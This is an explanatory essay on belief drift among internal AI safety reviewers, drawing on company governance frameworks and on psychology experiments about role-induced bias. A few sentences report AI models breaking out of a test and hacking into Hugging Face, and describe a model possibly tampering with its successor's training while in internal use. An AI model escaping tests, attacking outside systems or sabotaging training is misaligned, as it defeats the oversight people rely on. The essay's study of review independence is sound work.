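# Do safety staff come to share the beliefs of the organisations they check?

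## What is belief drift, and whose beliefs are in question?

Belief drift is a gradual, sincere shift of an internal reviewer's beliefs towards those of the organisation under review, caused by belonging to the organisation and not by evidence. An internal reviewer is anyone whom an organisation employs to check its work for danger, including the members of an in-house review board. At AI companies, some reviewers test a new model for abilities that could help a terrorist or a hacker, while others attack its safeguards, write up its risks or advise on whether to release it. Belief drift matters for AI because so much of the checking happens inside the companies. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and non-profit groups now do a growing share of the safety research that universities might once have done.

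Suppose a biologist joins an AI company because she thinks it underrates the chance that its models will help someone make a weapon. In her first year she refuses to support the release of a model that can talk a novice through failed laboratory steps, arguing that the tests cannot rule out serious help. Three years later she approves the release of a more capable model, though its test results are about as ambiguous as the old ones. Nobody has threatened her. If a friend asks what changed, she says she understands the problem better now. That may be true, but she may also have come to think the danger manageable because she has spent three years among colleagues who think so, and her approval alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

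### The reviewers and their employers

Safety researchers are the reviewers furthest from a release decision. They study how models misbehave and build the tests and training methods meant to prevent it. They seldom rule on a particular model, but they choose which failures to look for and what counts as finding one, and everyone who reviews a model later works from their results. Red teams act as attackers who try to get forbidden help out of a model or break its safeguards, and they decide what to probe and when to stop. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company weighs expert red-teaming alongside automated tests when it assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

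Other staff turn the findings into a judgement. Each large company publishes a safety framework, which sets out which AI capabilities trigger which precautions, and the written assessments follow from it. OpenAI produces a model report and, at launch, a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only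 when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to dangers that rivals' models create anyway.

At OpenAI, a standing committee called the Safety Advisory Group has the advisory role. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews the evidence on a model and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". These rules may since have changed. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its models neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

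A committee of directors sits above these employees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members when O'Brien (2025) interviewed its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most…*. The committee can halt a release. Kolter declined to say whether it ever had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. If it has not, outsiders cannot tell whether it saw no need to or did not dare to.

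The company hires and pays everyone in this chain below the directors and can dismiss them, but its milder powers probably matter more from day to day. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so it can let an awkward member's term run out instead of dismissing them. The members are OpenAI staff, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that the company did not name them in the framework. At Anthropic, the governance section of the policy covers the scaling officer's duties but not who appoints or removes the officer.

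Management can also reorganise the teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in late July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks, not long after some of the company's models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff are now each responsible for a subject. Whichever is correct, the decision lay with the people whose products the team examines.

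The thresholds leave room for drift because applying them takes judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the ability that one of its thresholds then described. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI also describes its threshold decisions as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. Two competent people can disagree about the same results, and one person's judgement can change over three years without any single result to explain it. The beliefs of the staff who draft risk reports and sit on advisory groups therefore matter most here, because these staff exercise the widest judgement and do so as employees.

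### Four other explanations

Saying that the biologist has drifted implies four things: she changed her mind, she believes what she now says, the decision was based on her view, and being part of the company is what persuaded her. Any of these could be false, and the explanation for her signature depends on which one is.

She may simply be censoring herself, which means keeping her belief but not voicing it. There is testimony that AI companies cause this. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. He said people learned to anticipate this and avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. One anonymous account cannot show how common this is, but it does suggest a way to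 detect self-censorship, which is to compare what people say under their own name at work with what they say in an anonymous survey or after they have left. A reviewer whose beliefs have sincerely drifted gives the same answer in all of these settings.

A group's average view can also change through selection, meaning who is hired, promoted, dismissed or leaves, even if nobody changes her mind. If the company recruits optimists and the most worried people quit, the safety team of 2026 will be calmer than the team of 2023 although each member thinks what she always thought. Because selection and drift can change the average in the same way, telling them apart requires following named individuals, which works only if somebody recorded their views when they arrived and keeps asking those who leave. Selection can't explain the biologist's case, since she made both decisions, but it is a possible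 explanation when the claim is about "the safety team".

Managers may also have overruled her. In that case she still holds her belief and has voiced it, but the company releases the model anyway. Outsiders see only the release, so to them the whole safety staff appears to have agreed. The difference between being overruled and drifting is in the internal records. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary, within limits for sensitive material. Anthropic's executives must send the board and the Trust both a Risk Report and the internal feedback on it. An overruled reviewer leaves a written objection in such records, dated before the decision, while a reviewer who has drifted leaves a recommendation to go ahead.

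Belief drift is hardest to distinguish from justified learning. A company's staff see evidence that outsiders don't, such as failed attacks on the safeguards, logs of real misuse, and results that are left out of system cards. Someone who arrives with fears based on public information ought to revise them, and sometimes she will move towards her employer's view because the employer was right. The natural check is to give the same evidence to competent people with no tie to the company. If their views shift about as far as hers did, the evidence is enough to explain her change, but if their views stay the same, belonging to the company becomes the more likely cause.

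That check is weaker than it sounds, because the company usually decides what goes into the file, and a file that misleads everyone equally would make drift look like learning. A reviewer who has worked with models for three years also has a feel for them that no file can convey, so she may be right to change her mind more than the file's readers do. The direction of her other revisions can help distinguish drift from learning. Inside information should be bad news at least some of the time, so a reviewer who has grown more worried about one danger and less about another appears to be learning. If every revision suits her employer, it is reasonable to suspect drift, though this doesn't prove it.

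People can also allege belief drift too easily. In *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, Lawrence Baxter, a law professor and former bank executive, describes a similar problem in the debate over regulators. He writes that capture is both a theory of why officials act as they do and an insult that the losing side throws at a decision it dislikes, even when the decision was correct. "Belief drift" can be used the same way. Anyone who thinks a model should not have been released can dismiss the insiders who approved it by saying their beliefs drifted. The insiders cannot easily answer, because people whose beliefs had drifted would sincerely deny it too. Without evidence of the kinds just described, the charge shows little more than that someone disagrees.

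### Independence and capture

Auditors, who have faced this problem for longer, distinguish two kinds of independence. A reviewer is independent in fact if her relationship with the organisation does not affect her judgement, and independent in appearance if an outsider would have no reason to suspect that it does. Independence in fact is what protects the public, but it is a state of mind that nobody can inspect, so rules mostly govern appearance.

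Anthropic's rules for the outside experts who review its Risk Reports, for example, bar a reviewing organisation from holding a financial interest in the company. The individuals who do the review and their superiors may not hold one either, or have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. A reviewer's income and reputation should also not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Someone could verify all these conditions from documents. An internal reviewer fails the financial ones because she draws a salary from the company and often holds its shares. Her financial ties don't prove that her judgement is biased, but they mean outsiders have to take her word that it isn't.

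A clean appearance doesn't guarantee impartiality either. Baxter describes officials who share backgrounds and assumptions with the executives they oversee, talk with them constantly, and look impartial while favouring the part of the industry they identify with. Writers on regulation call this cultural capture. AI safety has similar ties. Transformer found friends, former colleagues and couples among researchers at companies, outside testing groups and the funders of both. Its sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but Transformer concluded that the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Formal structure can also create that appearance. The safety committee that Kolter chairs belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, which places it above the company's management. The Foundation says it also holds a significant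 equity stake in the company.

Regulatory capture, the usual name for this kind of problem, was originally an idea about industries' interests rather than regulators' beliefs. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. He listed what an industry can want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. He used road haulage as an example. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where good roads were common, and where long railway hauls made trucks less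 of a threat to the railways.

Stigler's theory doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Legislators and officials respond to organised interests, and they could do so while knowing that the public loses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not occur in the article, although readers have associated the two ever since. An assessment that ProMarket published fifty years later lists the famous thesis first among the article's weaknesses, because it claims too much. Economic capture works through what people stand to gain, so in principle it can be countered by changing the incentives. But belief drift, if it happens, changes what the biologist believes, so she would go on approving models even after the incentives had gone.

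### Access and distance

Baxter explains why bank regulators cannot stay away from the people they review, which would be the obvious way to prevent belief drift. Finance is so technical that supervisors need the industry's expertise and must talk to the industry constantly, and he finds it hard to imagine bank supervision working any other way. He is equally sure that this closeness "distorts perceptions over time" and crowds out interests that officials hear from less often. He offers no way to keep the expertise and remove the distortion entirely, and concludes that some degree of capture is inevitable.

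The same difficulty is more acute at AI companies, because much of the danger may arise before any outsider sees the model. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing misses harm a model may do while the company is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every running copy of the model, and a tester who has only the model cannot examine those. Apollo argues that final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's but are employed by an outside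 body. Apollo is moving into that role itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but the gaps it describes are real.

Limited access is easier to notice than a shift in judgement. An evaluator at a distance can usually list what the company did not show her and publish that list as a limit on her findings. A reviewer whose judgement has shifted can't report the change in the same way, because to her it feels like having learned something. Companies and their critics can therefore argue about access in detail, but they can only suspect that a reviewer's judgement has suffered.

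Existing arrangements try to combine some inside knowledge with some independence. Anthropic lets its outside reviewers see Risk Reports with almost nothing removed and asks for public comments within 30 days, but insiders write the reports. OpenAI's safety committee has taken on Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and then spent years away from it, including time evaluating AI models for the US government. But under OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee relies on briefings from the company's leadership for major releases.

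## Can a job change what a person sincerely believes?

Inside a company it is hard to separate belief drift from silence, selection and honest learning, but experimenters can come close to ruling out all three. They assign people to a side at random, which removes selection. They give both sides the same file, so neither knows anything the other doesn't. They ask for answers in private and pay for accuracy, which removes most of the reason to hide a belief. Researchers in psychology, economics and law have run experiments of this kind since the early 1990s. In most of them, people who are given a side come to believe, apparently sincerely and in less than an hour, that the evidence favours it. It is much less certain whether the effect grows over years of employment.

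### How motivated reasoning works

The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), reviews decades of psychological experiments. People begin by searching their own memories for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want. In one study that Kunda describes, students who had been led to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall introverted episodes from their own lives, and slower to recall outgoing ones, than students who had been led to admire extraversion.

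The person then builds what she has found into an argument, sometimes adding a new theory. Someone who hopes to do well at university may work out why her personality suits academic life. If the argument looks good enough to persuade a neutral observer, she accepts the conclusion and feels she has been objective. She doesn't realise that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind, perhaps enough to justify the opposite view.

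People also treat new evidence unevenly. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) summarises research in which people concentrated on evidence for the conclusion they preferred. When they could not ignore contrary evidence, they often examined it more critically. This bias is difficult to notice in oneself because checking a surprising result for mistakes is good practice, and the bias lies in checking welcome results less carefully. If a test shows that a model helped a novice, the biologist may ask whether the novice had unusual training or the grader was too generous. If the next test shows no help, she may file the result without asking similar questions.

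Kunda also stresses that people give up a conclusion they would like to believe when they can't find a decent argument for it. In one experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a comparison group, but they still opposed it. Extraverts who were led to think well of introversion rated themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but still as far more extraverted than introverts did. This implies that reviewers' beliefs can move furthest where the evidence is ambiguous. A reviewer is unlikely to persuade herself that a model is harmless if it reliably guides beginners to a working weapon.

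A wish to be accurate can have the opposite effect. People who expect to have to justify their judgements think harder, and several common errors shrink. But in the experiments Kunda reviews on this point, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence, apparently because the error entered while they were taking the information in. Those participants had no reason to prefer one answer over another, but the order of events also mattered for people who did.

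### Learning one's side before or after reading the file

The best-known test of timing is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), which examined self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as fair or true what favours one's own side. The economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Pairs of volunteers played the two parties in a lawsuit, a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Each guessed how much a judge who had read those pages had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000, and wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement.

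The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees, and $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied. The researchers varied only when the pairs learned their sides. Half learned them before opening the file, and the other half learned them after reading it and making their guesses. The settlement rate was 72% among pairs who knew their sides while reading and 94% among those who found out afterwards.

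In earlier versions of the experiment, pairs whose guesses were further apart had settled less often, but that could have been because people who overrate their case also hate to compromise. In the 1995 version, such people were equally likely to be in either group. By the time the bargaining began, both groups also had the same roles, file and money at stake, so a desire to win can't explain the difference between them, but they had read the file differently. According to Autor, the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to take in information with a slant than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

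An employee is nearly always like the first group, because she knows who employs her before she opens the file. The biologist formed her original fears before she had a side, but she has read everything at work since then as a member of the company.

The 1995 result is less certain than its fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side early again reduced settlements, but by much less, and their statistical analysis favoured the possibility that there is no effect at all. They still count the replication as a success because the direction was the same and the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the lower settlement rate. That reading seems generous. The direction is probably right, but the original study seems to have overstated the size of the effect.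 Settlement is also an indirect measure of belief, and other researchers have measured belief directly.

### What advisers say when only accuracy pays

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each of them. All four read the same packet about E-Settle, a company for sale. The buyer and the seller announced what they thought it was worth. The advisers then endorsed their clients' figures or suggested changes, and stated the most a buyer should pay and the least a seller should accept. Slanted advice was to be expected at this stage, because the advisers' job was to help their clients.

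The advisers also gave a private valuation, which only the experimenter would see and which they were told to make as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any adviser who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. On average, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than half the professors' valuation. It is about 1.2 standard deviations, so it is somewhat larger than the typical spread among advisers on the same side.

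An adviser who knew that she was exaggerating for her client would have chosen a private figure closer to the middle, since only accuracy was rewarded at that stage. But the advisers' private figures stayed, on average, inside the ranges they had given publicly, which were $16.2 million to $20 million for the sellers' advisers and $9.4 million to $12.6 million for the buyers' advisers. Most likely, they believed what they had told their clients.

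The advisers also misjudged how far they had moved. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their private figure by $130,000 on average, but they were $4.2 million below the professors. They admitted to some bias when asked, so they knew about the problem and still could not correct for it. Advisers could also double their bonus by betting that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but those who were that close were no more likely to take the bet than those who were not.

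Moore and colleagues expected financial incentives to increase the bias. Some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on their client for further work. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even advisers on the flat fee, who gained nothing by helping, favoured their client. In a further experiment with another 112 people, every adviser received the flat fee and the researchers varied the relationship instead. Some advisers never met their client, some sat beside the client in near silence, and some first chatted for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The valuations were still $16.5 million among sellers' advisers and $11.3 million among buyers' advisers, with no significant difference between the three arrangements. Having a side was therefore enough to produce a large bias without a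 pay incentive or a friendly relationship. However, each combination of side and arrangement had only about nine advisers, so either experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendliness.

The private figures have other possible explanations. The advisers had already taken a public position and may have wanted to stay consistent with it. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that working professionals would feel the same pull more strongly. The advisers had also seen their client's number first, and their private figures tended to follow it, although the side they were on still had an effect after the researchers allowed for this. The $3 reward for candour was also small. The consistency explanation is the most interesting for AI companies because it suggests that people may come to hold a view because they have argued for it, which staff who draft risk reports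 do as part of their work.

The same paper includes a test on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer had counted all its membership fees as income for the current year, including payments for lifetime memberships. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor.

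That difference is a little over a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the one among the volunteers. But these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The evidence for sincerity is also weaker, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant when the auditors gave their own valuations, and nobody paid them for accuracy. The test is still valuable because auditors, like internal reviewers, are supposed to check rather than argue for anyone, and who had hired them still seemed to matter.

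### How small concessions could build up

These experiments lasted an afternoon at most. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues offer a theory, which they call moral seduction, of how the same bias could build up over years. They argue that most professionals don't notice how pressures to slant their conclusions gradually accumulate. They wanted partly to explain how Arthur Andersen could have signed off the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

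They illustrate it with an imaginary auditor. In the first year she accepts an accounting practice that the rules only just allow. In the second year the client goes slightly beyond the rules. Objecting now would cast doubt on her earlier decision, so she ignores it. In the third year she endorses accounts that clearly break the rules, because she doesn't want to admit the earlier errors and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are covering up what they have done.

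Two pressures push a safety worker to go along with the organisation she checks. The first is what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue a course of action in order to justify having started it. The second is that objecting immediately disappoints people she works with every day and may lose her income, whereas any penalty for going along would come later, if at all. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues add that people who must justify themselves to an audience with known views tend to shift towards those views and find reasons for doing so, often without intending to.

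AI models would suit this pattern because each is somewhat more capable than the last. A reviewer who approved the previous model has to explain why a small step should change her answer. If she can't, she approves the new one too, and it becomes the standard for the next comparison. After several rounds, she may have accepted a model that she would have refused if she had seen it at the start.

Moral seduction is only partly a theory of belief drift, though. In the invented example, the auditor may sincerely think the accounts are acceptable for the first two years, but by the fourth she knows they are not and is hiding it. The theory is also still a hypothesis, and researchers dispute whether real auditors change in this way. The 2006 article also claimed that people more readily approve someone else's slanted proposal than make one themselves, which would be a problem for any reviewer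 who signs off a colleague's draft. The later experiment on auditors did not support this claim. Half gave their own valuation before seeing the client's accounts and half gave it afterwards, and the order made no difference.

### Forensic experts, debaters and mortgage managers

Three studies tested people on work they knew well or on decisions with their own money. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous offenders were. The researchers randomly led each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired her. All the experts used the same case files and two standard scoring systems. Knutson and colleagues (2015) report in *More Than a Feelin'* that the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores.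 The difference reached 0.85 standard deviations in some comparisons, and it was larger on the scoring system that leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

This experiment is the closest of these to what an internal reviewer does. Trained people judged a danger from a file of mixed evidence, using a formal method meant to keep their preferences out. But the experts believed they were scoring for a client, so some may have knowingly adjusted their scores to suit that client, and there are no separate private answers to compare the scores with.

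Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where chance decides which side of a motion they argue. The researchers asked the debaters factual questions related to the motion and paid them for accurate answers. The debaters' factual beliefs leaned towards the side they had drawn, and they became more confident that their side was right. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. They are more striking because the debaters knew they had been assigned their side by chance and were practised at arguing either one.

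In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) traced the home purchases and sales of some 400 mid-level managers who had worked for years in the business of packaging mortgages into securities or investing in them. If these managers had known before the crash of 2008 that the housing market was dangerously overpriced, they could have sold their own houses or put off buying. On average they did neither. They were no more cautious than lawyers and stock analysts who had nothing to do with housing, and some groups increased their own exposure during the boom.

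A family home is a much stronger test of sincerity than a $3 bonus, and the managers appear to have believed in the market they were selling. But they weren't assigned to mortgage finance at random, so there may have been selection, with people who were already optimistic about housing more likely to enter the business and stay in it. This study therefore gives good evidence that the beliefs were sincere but hardly any about whether the job produced them. The experiments identify the cause, but they give weaker evidence of sincerity and follow people only briefly.

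### Training, warnings and rewards

Many of the participants in this research were students, and professionals might be less biased. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether legal training helps. Over six semesters, 391 law students at two leading American schools held mock Supreme Court arguments about a real insider-trading case, in randomly assigned roles. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win. About 50% of the students who had argued for the petitioner predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with about 20% of those who had argued for the other side and 40% of those who had played the judge. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

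These participants were still students, though well-trained ones, but the forensic experts and auditors showed the bias too. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study that found the same self-serving sense of what was fair in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. However, negotiators have tactical reasons to state such views whether or not they hold them. Together, the studies suggest that expertise may reduce the bias but does not remove it.

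Being told about the bias seems to help very little. Spamann reminded some of the students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among those who saw the reminder and 31 among comparable students who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In earlier work summarised in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), people who learned about self-serving bias before bargaining expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune themselves.

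The three researchers did find an exercise that reduced the bias. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to write down the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Without the exercise, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than defendants did. With it, the difference fell to about $4,700, and the share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%. The experiment had only 49 pairs, and the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But the result fits Kunda's account well. If the bias comes from never looking for contrary evidence, making people look for it should help, and telling them to be fair should not.

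Rewards for accuracy have worked less well. They did not remove the bias among Moore's advisers, and making them ten times larger did not remove it among the debaters. All these rewards were small compared with a career, and a reviewer who expected to lose her reputation over a wrong approval might well take more care. Kunda's review suggests that she would have to feel that risk before reading the test results.

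The averages in these experiments also don't show that everyone was biased. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is compatible with 70% of the students having no bias at all. A safety team could include several people whom the company's outlook hardly affects and others whom it affects a lot, and nobody yet knows how to tell them apart in advance.

### From an afternoon to several years

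These experiments show an immediate bias. If that were the only effect of having an employer, we would expect the biologist to have leaned towards the company from her first week. Her decisions changed only later, which the bias can't explain unless something made it grow. Moral seduction might make it grow, but the experiments do not test this.

These studies contain little evidence about the effect of time. In one semester of Spamann's study, the students learned their roles five days before the argument instead of on the day, and their bias was about the same size. But that semester was not chosen at random, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a large increase. The auditors' years of experience made no difference to their answers, but belief drift concerns time spent with the same client, and someone can work as an auditor for ten years without spending all ten with one client.

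Long employment could make the bias stronger than it is in a laboratory, because employees choose which company to join. According to Kunda, people change their attitudes to fit their conduct mainly when they acted freely and could foresee that harm might follow. Someone who left a university post to join an AI company, and stays while its models become more dangerous, has much more to justify to herself than a student who was assigned the role of seller in an experiment.

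A reviewer's role could also protect her from adopting the company's beliefs. Nearly all the participants had to argue for a side or advise a client, whereas a red teamer's task is to break the product, and she earns her colleagues' respect by succeeding. If people come to believe what their role requires them to argue, being a critic might make her more worried about the models even as belonging to the company makes her less worried. Only the test on auditors set a checker's duty against an employer's wishes, and the employer's effect was modest.

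Experience may not correct a reviewer's bias, even though she eventually sees how her decisions turn out. Babcock and colleagues doubt that it does so even for people who go to court repeatedly, because a litigant who keeps losing can blame the judges. Reviewers of AI models get even worse feedback, because the harms that matter most are rare. A model that should never have been released will probably cause no catastrophe in its first year, and the reviewer who approved it will count that year as evidence that she was right.

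## How can a team's view shift when few of its members change their minds?

The experiments assigned people a side but gave them almost no colleagues. A reviewer at an AI company spends years hearing what her colleagues think, while some of them leave and others join. Even if every member of a safety team reads the test results fairly, the team's average estimate of the danger can fall because a few worried members move towards the majority view as they talk with colleagues, or because they leave and less worried people replace them.

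### Influence from colleagues

In the 1990s Friedkin and Johnsen proposed a simple rule for how opinions move through a group, whose origins *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes. Each person repeatedly mixes what others think now with what she thought at the start. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives the rule in this form:

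$$x_i(k+1) = \lambda_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j(k) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is person $i$'s opinion after $k$ rounds of discussion, which for a reviewer could be her estimate of the chance that a new model will fail seriously. Her starting opinion is $x_i(0)$, and $n$ is the number of people in the group. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ relies on person $j$'s current opinion. Her weights, including her weight $w_{ii}$ on her own current opinion, add up to 1. Her susceptibility to influence, $\lambda_i$, lies between 0 and 1. As *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains, someone with a susceptibility of 0 never moves from her starting opinion, while someone with a susceptibility of 1 is fully open to the others.

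Suppose a reviewer arrives thinking that the chance of a serious failure is 30%. Her colleagues all put it at 5% and never budge. Her susceptibility is 0.8, and she puts half the weight on her own current opinion and half on theirs. Her estimate in each round, in per cent, is then

$$x(k+1) = 0.8\,[0.5\,x(k) + 0.5 \times 5] + 0.2 \times 30 = 0.4\,x(k) + 8$$

After one round she is at 20%, after two at 16%, and after three at 14.4%. She settles at the point where another round would not move her, which is where $x = 0.4x + 8$. That gives $0.6x = 8$, so $x$ is about 13%.

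Now put her in a team whose members all started at 30% and are as susceptible as she is. Each of them gives 90% of the weight to herself and her teammates and only 10% to the rest of the company. The team moves together, so one equation covers everyone in it:

$$x = 0.8\,[0.9\,x + 0.1 \times 5] + 0.2 \times 30 = 0.72\,x + 6.4$$

This time $0.28x = 6.4$, and they settle at about 23%. The company's opinion and her susceptibility are the same in both cases, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from whom she listens to. If managers split the team up among the product groups, its members' estimates could fall from 23% to 13% without anyone offering them a new argument.

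The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With a susceptibility of 1, the lone reviewer would end at 5%, in full agreement with her colleagues. Friedkin and Johnsen's original theory links susceptibility to the weight a person gives her own current opinion, so a susceptibility of 0.8 means a weight of only 0.2. Under that rule, she would settle at about 11%. The *Tutorial* drops this link, as does the example. The *Tutorial* also allows for an anchor other than the starting opinion, such as the media, so a reviewer who keeps in touch with outside critics might hold her position better than one who has only the memory of what she used to think.

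The rule also limits how far conversation can shift opinions. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives conditions under which opinions settle, and in that case each person's final opinion is a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions. The lone reviewer's final opinion gives one third of the weight to her own starting opinion and two thirds to her colleagues'. This kind of conversation therefore cannot make anyone calmer than the calmest person in the company was at the start, which is 5% in the example. The small concessions of moral seduction could take someone below that level.

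Some of this movement may not be belief drift. Colleagues' opinions are evidence, and a newcomer who finds that several competent people disagree with her should probably move somewhat towards their view. In the example, the first drop, to 20%, might be a sensible response to learning what they think. The rest of the fall comes from hearing the same people repeat the same figure, which gives her no new evidence.

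In *Opinion Dynamics*, the equation instead describes changes in the opinion a person expresses, while her innate opinion stays fixed. The reviewer would then say 13% in meetings and still believe 30%, which is self-censorship. The arithmetic is the same under either reading, so a record of what people said at work could fit the rule perfectly without showing that anybody's beliefs had changed.

### Hiring and leaving

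In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed an explanation of how organisations fill with similar people that doesn't require anyone to influence anyone else. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise it as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations pick applicants who resemble their current staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. If the cycle applies to beliefs about AI, a very worried researcher would be less likely to apply to an AI company, less likely to be hired, and more likely to resign if hired.

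The members of a hypothetical team of ten put the chance of a serious failure at 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, an average of 20%. If the three most worried members leave, the average falls to 11.4%. If the company then hires three people who each put the chance at 5%, the average falls to 9.5%, less than half the original figure, although nobody has changed her mind. The highest estimate is now 20%, so a member who holds it has gone from being near the middle of the team to being one of its two most worried members.

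The research on Schneider's theory mostly concerns personality, so it bears on beliefs about risk only by analogy. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations in the United States and found that managers' personalities differed by organisation. But a comparison at one time can't show how these differences arose, since managers in the same organisation might have grown alike after they arrived. In-Sue Oh and colleagues used a better design for *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, measuring organisations several times. According to a summary by the Fox School of Business, *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, they found that organisations become more uniform in personality over time.

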